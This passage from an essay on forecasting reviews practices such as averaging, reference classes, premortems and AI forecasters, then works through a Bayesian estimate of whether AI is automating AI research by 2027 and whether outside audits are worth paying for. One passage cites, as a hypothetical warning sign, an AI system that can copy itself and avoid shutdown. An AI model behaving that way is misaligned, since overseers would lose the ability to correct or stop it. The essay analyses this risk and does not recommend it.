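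Regular review can reduce both errors, because a forecast that nobody revisits may be too low or too high, but it can also give a forecaster more opportunities to overreact. Hickman's *How Not To Predict The Future*, an article in the magazine Asterisk, describes how a crowd overreacted on INFER, a forecasting site that the US government uses. The question was whether Myanmar would hold national elections by the end of 2023. In February the ruling junta published new election rules and announced plans to test voting machines. The crowd's forecast rose from 35% on February 10 to 58% on March 6, then fell to about zero by December as no further signs of an election appeared.

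That rise implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.6 for the news, which might have been fair if the preparations had been a surprise, but a forecaster at 35% must already have expected some. Chinmay Ingalagavi, who supplied the example, said that when everyone else makes large changes, it is easy to forget how much of the news one's last forecast had allowed for. Writing down what the current forecast assumes would help forecasters remember.

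One outcome can't prove that 58% was too high, and the junta began holding elections in December 2025, two years after the deadline. Hickman calls the episode an overcorrection, though nobody on the site seems to have been compensating for an earlier error. It looks more like the overreaction to weak evidence in the card-deck experiments, made worse because forecasters could see each other's forecasts change.

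### Averaging, and pushing the average away from 50%

Taking the mean or median of several forecasts is the easiest practice. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues) found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets and some more complex statistical methods also reduce bias and extract more information. Averaging therefore helps against both errors when people are wrong in different directions, as the COVID-19 modelers often were. It does not correct a mistake that everyone shares, such as extending the same outdated trend. According to Atanasov (2023), the skill of the forecasters may matter more to a crowd's accuracy than how their forecasts are combined.

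The Good Judgment Project's best formula gave more weight to better forecasters and less to old forecasts, and then pushed the result away from 50%. The reason for that last step, which forecasters call extremizing, is that each person may hold only part of the evidence. Suppose two forecasters both start at 50%, and each sees a different, independent test with a likelihood ratio of 3. Each will say 75%, and so will their average, but the two tests together justify 90%. A common correction is

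adjusted odds = (average odds)^a

With a = 2, odds of 3 to 1 become 9 to 1, which is correct here. If both forecasters had seen the same test, the correct probability would have been 75%, and the correction would have made the combined forecast overconfident.

For an unprecedented event, the main danger is that the correction will push a low forecast too low. An average of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and with a = 2 these become 1 to 361, a probability of 0.3%. If all the forecasters had arrived at 5% because nothing like the event had ever happened, the correction would count that one fact twice and turn reasonable doubt about the event into near certainty that it won't happen.

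### Reference class forecasting

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of large construction projects, turned the reference class into a planning procedure. A planner collects finished projects of the same kind, works out how far each one exceeded its budget, and uses those overruns to adjust the new budget. Under guidance that he helped prepare for the British transport department in 2004, a rail project needed 40% added to its estimated cost for an even chance of staying within budget, or 57% for an 80% chance.

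Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke tested reference class forecasting on data from real projects and found that it predicted cost and duration better than the usual techniques. It counters the optimism of people who plan or sell something, so it mainly reduces false alarms. Planners can also use it to anticipate bad surprises if they consider the whole distribution of past outcomes. When Bent Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier examined 1,471 computing projects, the average cost overrun was only 27%, but one project in six overran by about 200%.

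No reference class can include a kind of outcome that has never occurred. In 1934, a list of every nucleus that anyone had bombarded with neutrons would only have given physicists more reason to ignore Ida Noddack's suggestion that uranium nuclei might break into large fragments.

### Considering the opposite and premortems

Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested a remedy for one-sided reading of evidence in 1984. They gave students who supported or opposed the death penalty two invented studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it does not. Students without special instructions found the study on their own side more convincing and came away with stronger views. Telling students to be as fair as possible made no real difference. A third group had to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study's methods the same way if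 it had reached the opposite result, and this largely removed the bias.

The question can be asked about either view, so it could help both skeptics and enthusiasts. But the experiment measured changes in students' attitudes, which could not be scored because there was no correct answer. Other work suggests keeping the exercise short. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker found that asking people for ten ways an event could have turned out differently increased hindsight bias, apparently because people who struggled to think of ten concluded that the real outcome had been inevitable.

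In a premortem, a technique popularized by the psychologist Gary Klein, a team imagines that its plan has failed and writes down why. Management articles often state that this makes people 30% better at identifying the causes of future outcomes. Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington ran the 1989 experiment behind that figure. They found that people produced more reasons for an outcome when they imagined it as certain, but they did not test whether the reasons were correct. In a later experiment, Klein and two colleagues had students evaluate a university's plan for a flu epidemic, and a premortem lowered the students' confidence in the plan more than other kinds of criticism did. The experiment could not establish whether the students had been overconfident, so the drop may not have been an improvement.

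Imagining how things might change can also make change seem too likely. In September 2022 Hickman listed ways Xi Jinping might stop being general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party by the end of the year, gave each a small probability, and got a 28% chance that he would go. The INFER crowd gave it 6%, and he stayed. It is easy to think of more ways and to give one 2% when it should get 0.1%. How a forecaster divides up a question matters just as much. When Hickman estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, a chain of six conditions gave 16.1%, while a colleague's scheme based on motive, means and opportunity gave 1.7%. Hickman advises trying several schemes and averaging the results.

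### Adversarial collaboration

People with opposing views can also work on a question together. In a 2023 study published in March 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, most of them superforecasters, spend eight weeks reading, debating and looking for the sources of their disagreement. At the start, the median member of the worried group gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median skeptic gave 0.1%. At the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%.

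The skeptics and the worried group remained far apart. A skeptic at 0.12% would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200 to reach 20%. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap, since each group could describe the other's arguments. Much of the disagreement was about timing. When asked about a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the skeptics gave a probability of 30% and the worried group 40%.

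Nobody knows which group is closer to the truth, so the exercise can't show whether the method reduces misses or false alarms. It produced a list of events before 2030 that would change people's minds, such as an outside evaluator finding that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Participants expected even the best of these to close only a small part of the gap between the groups. But each group had said in advance what would count as evidence, which makes it harder to explain the result away later. Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend structured disagreement rather than consensus, because a policymaker needs to know whether experts differ about facts, theories or values.

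### AI systems as forecasters and assistants

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, a standard set of questions about future events. Several AI agents search the news separately, and each gives a probability. A supervising agent runs further searches to settle their disagreements, and a final step moves the result away from 50%. On 1,610 harder questions from a prediction market, the system did slightly worse than the market price, but a combination of the two did better than the market price alone.

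The researchers found two faults in the models that human forecasters will recognize. First, the models hedged, and might forecast 60% when 85% was right. For a rare event, hedging makes the forecast too high and produces false alarms. Second, when a model merged several forecasts by judgment, it gave too much weight to outliers and did worse than a plain average. Asking it to find and check the disputed facts worked better.

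Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested another check in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. A candidate cannot be more likely to win by at least five points than by at least one, but AI systems often make this error when they answer the two questions separately. The researchers trained a small model to compare the answers to related questions, along with the reasoning behind each, and reconcile them. This reduced the Brier score by 9.3% on questions from May to July 2026, compared with 6.6% for averaging ten separate runs. Pushing forecasts away from 50% made them 1.7% worse, although it had helped the Bridgewater system, so whether a correction helps can depend on the forecaster.

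People can also use the consistency check, which, unlike most checks on forecasts, works before the outcome is known. An expert who gives a 5% chance that AI will run a research project alone by 2030, and a 10% chance that it will run a whole laboratory alone by then, has made a mistake whatever happens. The check doesn't show which figure is wrong, and forecasts that are consistent with each other may still all be too low.

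AI can also advise human forecasters. In a trial published in 2025, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues asked 991 people to answer six forecasting questions with help from an AI assistant. Some people had an older, weaker model. Others had one of two advanced assistants, one told to reason like a superforecaster and the other told to be overconfident and ignore base rates. People with either advanced assistant were about a quarter more accurate than those with the older model, although one unusual question affected the results a lot. Since even the assistant told to reason badly helped, the benefit may have come more from the information the assistants supplied than from good advice about reasoning.

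### Whether the results carry over to unprecedented events

The Good Judgment Project's questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, and most concerned events with plenty of precedent, such as elections and border clashes. *Superforecasting* (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016) advises companies to train on predictions of intermediate difficulty and not to spend effort on those that seem impossible. Many questions about unprecedented technologies look like the second kind. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasters of human-level AI also lack the resolved cases they would need to check their calibration.

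Whether a practice helps depends on the direction of the error. Volunteers in the tournament expected too much change, so practices that lowered their estimates improved their scores. Forecasters of AI benchmarks have mostly expected too little change, so the same practices could make their forecasts worse. Selecting forecasters by past accuracy has this weakness too, because it favors people who were accurate in a setting where the status quo survived about four times in five. In 2022, superforecasters underestimated AI progress by more than AI experts did.

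The superforecasters, however, scored much better in the tournament than a fixed guess of 19% could have, so they were also good at telling which changes would come. Atanasov and colleagues found that forecasters who made small updates tended to be more accurate, even on questions that ended in change. But they warn that this may not hold where large shifts are common, as in drug trials, which release a few very informative results.

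If a forecaster at 10% sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 30, the forecast should rise to 77%. Someone who never moves by more than ten points a week would take seven weeks to get there. Physicists in January 1939 were right to update within days. A forecaster can prepare for such a jump by deciding beforehand what would justify one. Sarma and colleagues propose triggers for reassessment, such as AI that can complete software projects of several weeks on its own. A forecaster can also assign an explicit probability that the old record no longer applies, to keep a base rate from reinforcing normalcy bias.

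These safeguards are sensible, but they haven't been tested in anything like the Good Judgment Project's trials. The practices with the best evidence worked on short-term questions, mostly by reducing false alarms. Considering the opposite and other practices that should work equally well against normalcy bias and overcorrection have been tested far less rigorously.

| Practice | Error it reduces | Error it may worsen | Evidence for unprecedented events |
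|---|---|---|---|
| Probability training | False alarms, mainly through less noise | Misses, if the base rate is out of date | Weak: good trials, but on short questions |
| Teams that criticize each other | False alarms | Either, if members copy one another | Weak: good trials, but on short questions |
| Selecting top forecasters | False alarms, and some misses through better information | Misses | Mixed: worse than experts on AI, better on climate |
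| Frequent, small updates | Both | Misses, when change is sudden | Weak: a correlation on short questions |
| Averaging | Both, when people err in different directions | Neither, but shared errors remain | Moderate: helped early in the COVID-19 pandemic |
| Pushing the average away from 50% | Both, when people hold different evidence | Misses, when the average is low | Very weak: results vary even on ordinary questions |
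| Reference class forecasting | False alarms | Misses | Weak: strongest for construction projects |
| Considering the opposite | Both, in principle | Neither, if kept short | Very weak: experiments on attitudes |
| Premortems | Overconfidence in a plan | False alarms | Very weak: no test of accuracy |
| Adversarial collaboration | Unknown | Unknown | Weak: one direct trial, which moved few views |
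| AI forecasters and assistants | Both, on short questions | False alarms, if the model hedges on rare events | Very weak: no long-range results yet |

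## A claim about automated AI research assessed step by step

The claim that "AI is automating AI research" can mean quite different things. A forecaster assigning it a probability in December 2026 could split it into three claims: that Anthropic's progress has about doubled in pace, that AI is the main cause, and that the speed-up will compound until AI does all AI research by the end of 2027.

The findings below are real, but every probability and likelihood ratio the forecaster assigns to them is illustrative. Another careful person could choose different values.

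### Deciding what would settle each claim

| Claim | It counts as true if | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled pace | An outside evaluator finds that Anthropic's capability index gained at least 25 points a year on average from October 2025 to April 2027 | June 30, 2027 |
| AI as the main cause | At least two of three outside evaluators who see the unredacted evidence attribute more than half of the extra speed in October 2026 to AI | December 31, 2027 |
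| Full automation | For a full month, AI systems at one company choose, run and interpret the research, while people only set goals, budgets and safety limits | December 31, 2027, with six more months for an evaluator to confirm it |

The 25-point figure is based on the index's history. 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, gives the yearly gain as about 15 points before October 2025 and about 29 since. If progress returned to the old pace after October 2026, the average over the 18 months would be just over 24 points a year, and the claim would fail. The rule therefore separates a lasting change from a single jump. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's models are approaching the top scores on the current tests, so the evaluator would need to add harder ones. If nobody publishes a result, the forecaster should cancel the question instead of scoring it as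 false.

No one can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI, so the rule about the cause has to rely on judgment. The rule specifies a month because METR thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025.

Full automation is a stricter test than the "superhuman AI researcher" that Lifland and colleagues expect in 2027. Their milestone compares AI working alone with people working alone, so a company could reach it and still get better results by keeping its human researchers. Treating their forecast as a forecast of full automation therefore gives a probability that is too high.

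### Has the pace doubled?

Claims that a technology has moved to a permanently faster pace have a poor record. Internet traffic stopped doubling every 100 days, and life expectancy never sped up as Kurzweil predicted. The forecaster guesses that 10% of such claims hold up. Recent AI trends suggest a higher figure, since Epoch AI's index began rising nearly twice as fast in 2024, and Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026 looked far too low by March. The forecaster would start at 40% based on those cases. The forecaster has no strong reason to prefer either reference class, so the starting estimate is the average of the two figures, 25%, or odds of 1 to 3.

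| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 | 5 | A result like this has a 60% chance if the pace doubled and 12% if it did not, since other analyses gave as little as 1.1 |
| The estimate falls to 1.4 with all developers included | 0.7 | This is a little more likely if Anthropic's index exaggerates the change |
| METR reached its conclusion after seeing the redacted evidence | 2 | METR could have been wrong, but it saw much more than the public |
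| Articles repeat METR's findings | 1 | They contain no new data |

The ratios multiply to 7, which gives odds of 7 to 3, or 70%.

A reader with normalcy bias would focus on the estimate of 1.1 and stay at 25%. Readers can check for this by imagining that the main estimate had been 1.1 and that other analyses had gone up to 2.9. If they would then have called the matter settled, they are citing uncertainty only when it suits them. An overcorrecting reader is more likely to make a mistake in the last row of the table.

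### Counting the same evidence more than once

In the week after METR's assessment, Cotra wrote that AI was dramatically accelerating AI research, and the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts to 2027. A reader who starts at 25% might give each of these three reports a likelihood ratio of 3. If the reports were independent, their combined ratio would be 27, and the reader would end at 90%. If they all rest on the same data, the combined ratio is about 3, and the reader should end at 50%.

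These reports are much closer to the second case. Cotra did not see the redacted evidence, and Lifland and colleagues call METR's report the "single biggest source" of their change. They did add reasoning and some other data, so their reports deserve a little weight. We can find out how much by assuming that METR's report is already known and asking how much more likely the next report is if the claim is true than if it is false. If that ratio is 1.2 for both later reports, the combined ratio is about 4.3 and the probability is 59%.

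People find it hard to correct for overlap between sources even when the overlap is visible. Enke and Zimmermann, in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, had participants estimate an unknown number from four reports. In one version, a single clue appeared in all four reports, alone in one and averaged with a different clue in each of the other three. Someone who averages the reports gives the repeated clue 62.5% of the weight, when it deserves 25%. On a scale from 0 (full correction for the overlap) to 1 (no correction), the median participant scored 0.68, equivalent to giving the repeated clue about half the weight. Paying people more barely helped. In a simpler version of the task the median was 0, which means many people can correct for the overlap once they see how the reports are related. A reader of AI news can get some of the same benefit by writing next to each article where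 its numbers came from.

### Redacted evidence and interested sources

METR saw the redacted number, so readers can assign a likelihood ratio to METR's conclusion even though they can't assign one to the number itself. If METR would have concluded "about twice as fast" 70% of the time when this was true and 35% of the time when it was not, the ratio is 2. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which is a reason for a higher ratio, since the team does not seem to have simply confirmed what it already believed. On the other hand, METR said that much of the hidden evidence could be read in several ways.

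The redaction should count as almost no evidence either way, because a company might hide strong evidence from rivals or weak evidence from the public. Still, redactions on this scale are not routine. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, METR stated that, except where noted, no other redacted information was important to its conclusions. An evaluator can help readers weigh hidden evidence by describing what kind it is. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the private material METR used, such as results from Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

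Anthropic's own statements need a different adjustment because the company has incentives in both directions. It is selling shares, so it benefits from looking fast, but crossing the threshold in its safety policy would bring unwelcome scrutiny. Brinsa notes that its chief executive had also called in September for the industry to slow down. The forecaster can therefore ask how likely Anthropic would be to make each statement if it were false, rather than discount them all by the same amount. Enthusiastic staff polls could easily appear whether or not the claim is true, so they get a ratio of only 1.25. Statements that make the company look less impressive are more believable, such as its caveat that its eightfold rise in code "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

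Anthropic also had one of its models, Mythos 5, check a draft of its August risk report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company gave the model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, left out or over-redacted anything. The check took 24 minutes, and the review began with a disclosure of the conflict of interest. Such a check may catch mistakes, but because Anthropic made both the model and the report, a clean result would be only very weak evidence that the report was right.

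### Is AI the main cause?

The forecaster now assumes that the pace has doubled. AI progress also sped up in 2024, when AI did very little of the research. Based on earlier speed-ups like that one, the forecaster would give AI a 15% chance of being the main cause this time. But AI now writes most of Anthropic's code, and when an industry speeds up soon after adopting a new tool for much of its work, the tool might be the main cause half the time. The average of the two estimates is about a third, or odds of 1 to 2.

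The forecaster gives a ratio of 2 to METR's confidence that training compute did not cause the acceleration, because it rules out a leading alternative explanation. METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration gets another 2. It would have gotten a 3 if it had come from a separate team with separate data. Readers can't check either judgment, because Anthropic redacted both the evidence on compute (according to 新智元) and METR's reasons for crediting AI (according to Cotra). The staff polls get 1.25. Google DeepMind's report of no significant speed-up, although AI writes most of its code too, gets 0.6. Multiplying these ratios gives 3, which brings the odds to 3 to 2, or a probability of 60%. The chance that the pace has doubled *and* AI is the main cause is therefore 70% × 60% = 42%.

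METR's 80% is a guess at AI's share of the speed-up, but it is easy to misread as an 80% chance that AI is the main cause. An overcorrecting reader who makes this mistake will notice it by writing down what each percentage is a percentage *of*. A reader with normalcy bias might refuse to credit AI until someone has excluded every other cause, yet accept hiring as the explanation on one researcher's word. Holding both explanations to the same standard would expose this inconsistency.

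### Will the speed-up compound?

Suppose that AI has doubled the pace and that nobody deliberately slows development. Past predictions that a technology would soon drive its own rapid improvement mostly failed, so the forecaster puts their success rate at 10%. Forecasts that extended recent AI trends did much better, though the *AI 2027* scenario predicted faster progress than has occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at 65% of the scenario's pace, the final phase from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The forecaster puts the success rate of trend-based forecasts at 40%. The average of the two rates is 25%, or odds of 1 to 3.

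The AI Futures Project's extrapolations share so much data that the forecaster gives the whole set a ratio of 2. The group urges companies to pause, which is a reason to examine its early dates closely, but its recent revisions do not look like overcorrection. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the group's dates slightly earlier in August, and the November update moved them earlier again. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, three in a row would go the same way a quarter of the time, so this is weak evidence that the group had been changing its mind too little.

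METR's finding of no obvious bottleneck over the next year gets a ratio of 1.5. AI's weak research judgment and its limited role in the most important parts of model training count against full automation, and together they get 0.5. The combined ratio is 1.5, which gives odds of 1 to 2, or 33%. If there is also a 20% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent full automation by the deadline, the probability falls to 27%.

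Full automation could still arrive if the pace has not doubled or if AI is not the main cause, perhaps through another company. The forecaster gives that a 5% chance:

0.42 × 27% + 0.58 × 5% = 14%

A reader with normalcy bias would use only the long record of failed predictions. The remedy is to state a probability that the record no longer applies and say what evidence would raise it. An overcorrecting reader who had laughed at the idea of AI solving a Millennium problem might now jump from 25% to 80% on the question of compounding. That jump implies a likelihood ratio of 12, while the forecaster found 1.5, and the reader should be able to list the evidence that accounts for the difference. The Navier–Stokes proof would account for little of it, because it is weak evidence about research judgment.

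### How much the answer depends on the inputs

| Inputs | Doubled pace | AI as main cause, if the pace doubled | Full automation, if AI doubled the pace | Full automation overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 25% | 21% | 8% | 2% |
| Central | 70% | 60% | 27% | 14% |
| High | 90% | 86% | 65% | 53% |

The low and high rows push every input in the same direction, which few people would do. Changing one input at a time shows which ones matter most. If the starting probability for compounding is 10% or 40% instead of 25%, the overall figure becomes 8% or 20%. Doubling the weight on METR's conclusion about the pace only raises it to 16%. A reader who gives no weight to anything that depends on redacted evidence, including METR's findings on compute, AI's share and bottlenecks, ends up at 7%. The redactions could therefore change the figure by a factor of two, and publishing the evidence might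 raise or lower it.

### Whether to pay for outside audits

METR's assessment took about half a year of one person's work. Repeating it every quarter at six companies would take about 13 person-years, so suppose the audits cost $20 million a year. Suppose also that unsupervised full automation would cause $100 billion of damage and that audits would avert 2% of it, or $2 billion. By the C/L rule, the audits are worth buying if the probability of full automation is above 1%. Every probability in the table is above 1%, so people whose estimates are 2% and 53% can support the same audits without agreeing on the probability.

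Side effects could change this result. If leaks from the audits helped rival companies go faster and caused an expected $200 million of harm, the threshold would rise to 11%. The central estimate of 14% would be only slightly above it, and the reader whose estimate is 7% should oppose the audits. That reader and someone who holds the central estimate would learn more by discussing how to prevent leaks than by arguing about timelines.

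### What should change the estimates by June 2027

The forecaster can write down now which observations would change each estimate:

| Claim and current estimate | Observation that should raise it | Observation that should lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled pace: 70% | The index gains at least 15 points in the six months after October 2026 (to 88%) | It gains 8 points or fewer, about the old pace (to 44%) |
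| AI as the main cause: 60% | Teams that randomly lose access to the best models make much less progress on real research (to 75%) | They make nearly as much progress as before (to 43%) |
| Full automation, if AI doubled the pace and nobody slows down: 33% | Claude leads over half of Anthropic's AI research, and outside reviewers find its choice of experiments useful (to 60%) | Its share stays below 35%, or reviewers still find its choices poor (to 14%) |

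Sarma and colleagues similarly suggest that planners revisit their assumptions if AI has substantially automated more than 50% of AI research. According to Mowshowitz, Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027.

The overall probability would rise from 14% to about 33% if all three estimates rose, and drop to about 6% if all three fell. Those figures assume each observation is new evidence, but a single strong model could produce several of them at once.

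Readers can also use the table to test their own forecasts today. With these ratios, and leaving aside results in between, the forecaster should expect the higher index gain with a probability of about 60%. A reader who feels 90% sure of seeing it should already be above 70% on the doubled pace, and waiting for the result before raising the estimate is a form of underreaction.

### Whether such numbers are too precise

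The obvious objection to the 14% figure is that it looks like a measurement but is a product of the forecaster's guesses. Splitting the question differently could give another answer, as it did in Hickman's estimates of existential risk. Sarma and colleagues advise planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios and not as "point estimates to optimize around". They point out that defense planners prepare for plausible and serious contingencies without first agreeing on the odds. They add that a decision-maker can learn little from a 20% forecast about whether a given action would change the odds.

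Much of this is right. The forecaster should say "about one in seven, with reasonable inputs giving anything from 2% to about 50%", and should not let a decision depend on the difference between 14% and 11%, as the audit decision did once leaks were included. But a planner who calls a scenario "plausible" is also judging its probability, without giving a number that others can dispute. In 1976, "strong possibility" was used for estimates of a swine flu pandemic as low as 2%. With explicit inputs, a skeptic can say that the 40% for recent AI trends is too high, and both sides can see that changing it to 20% lowers the final answer from 14% to about 10%.
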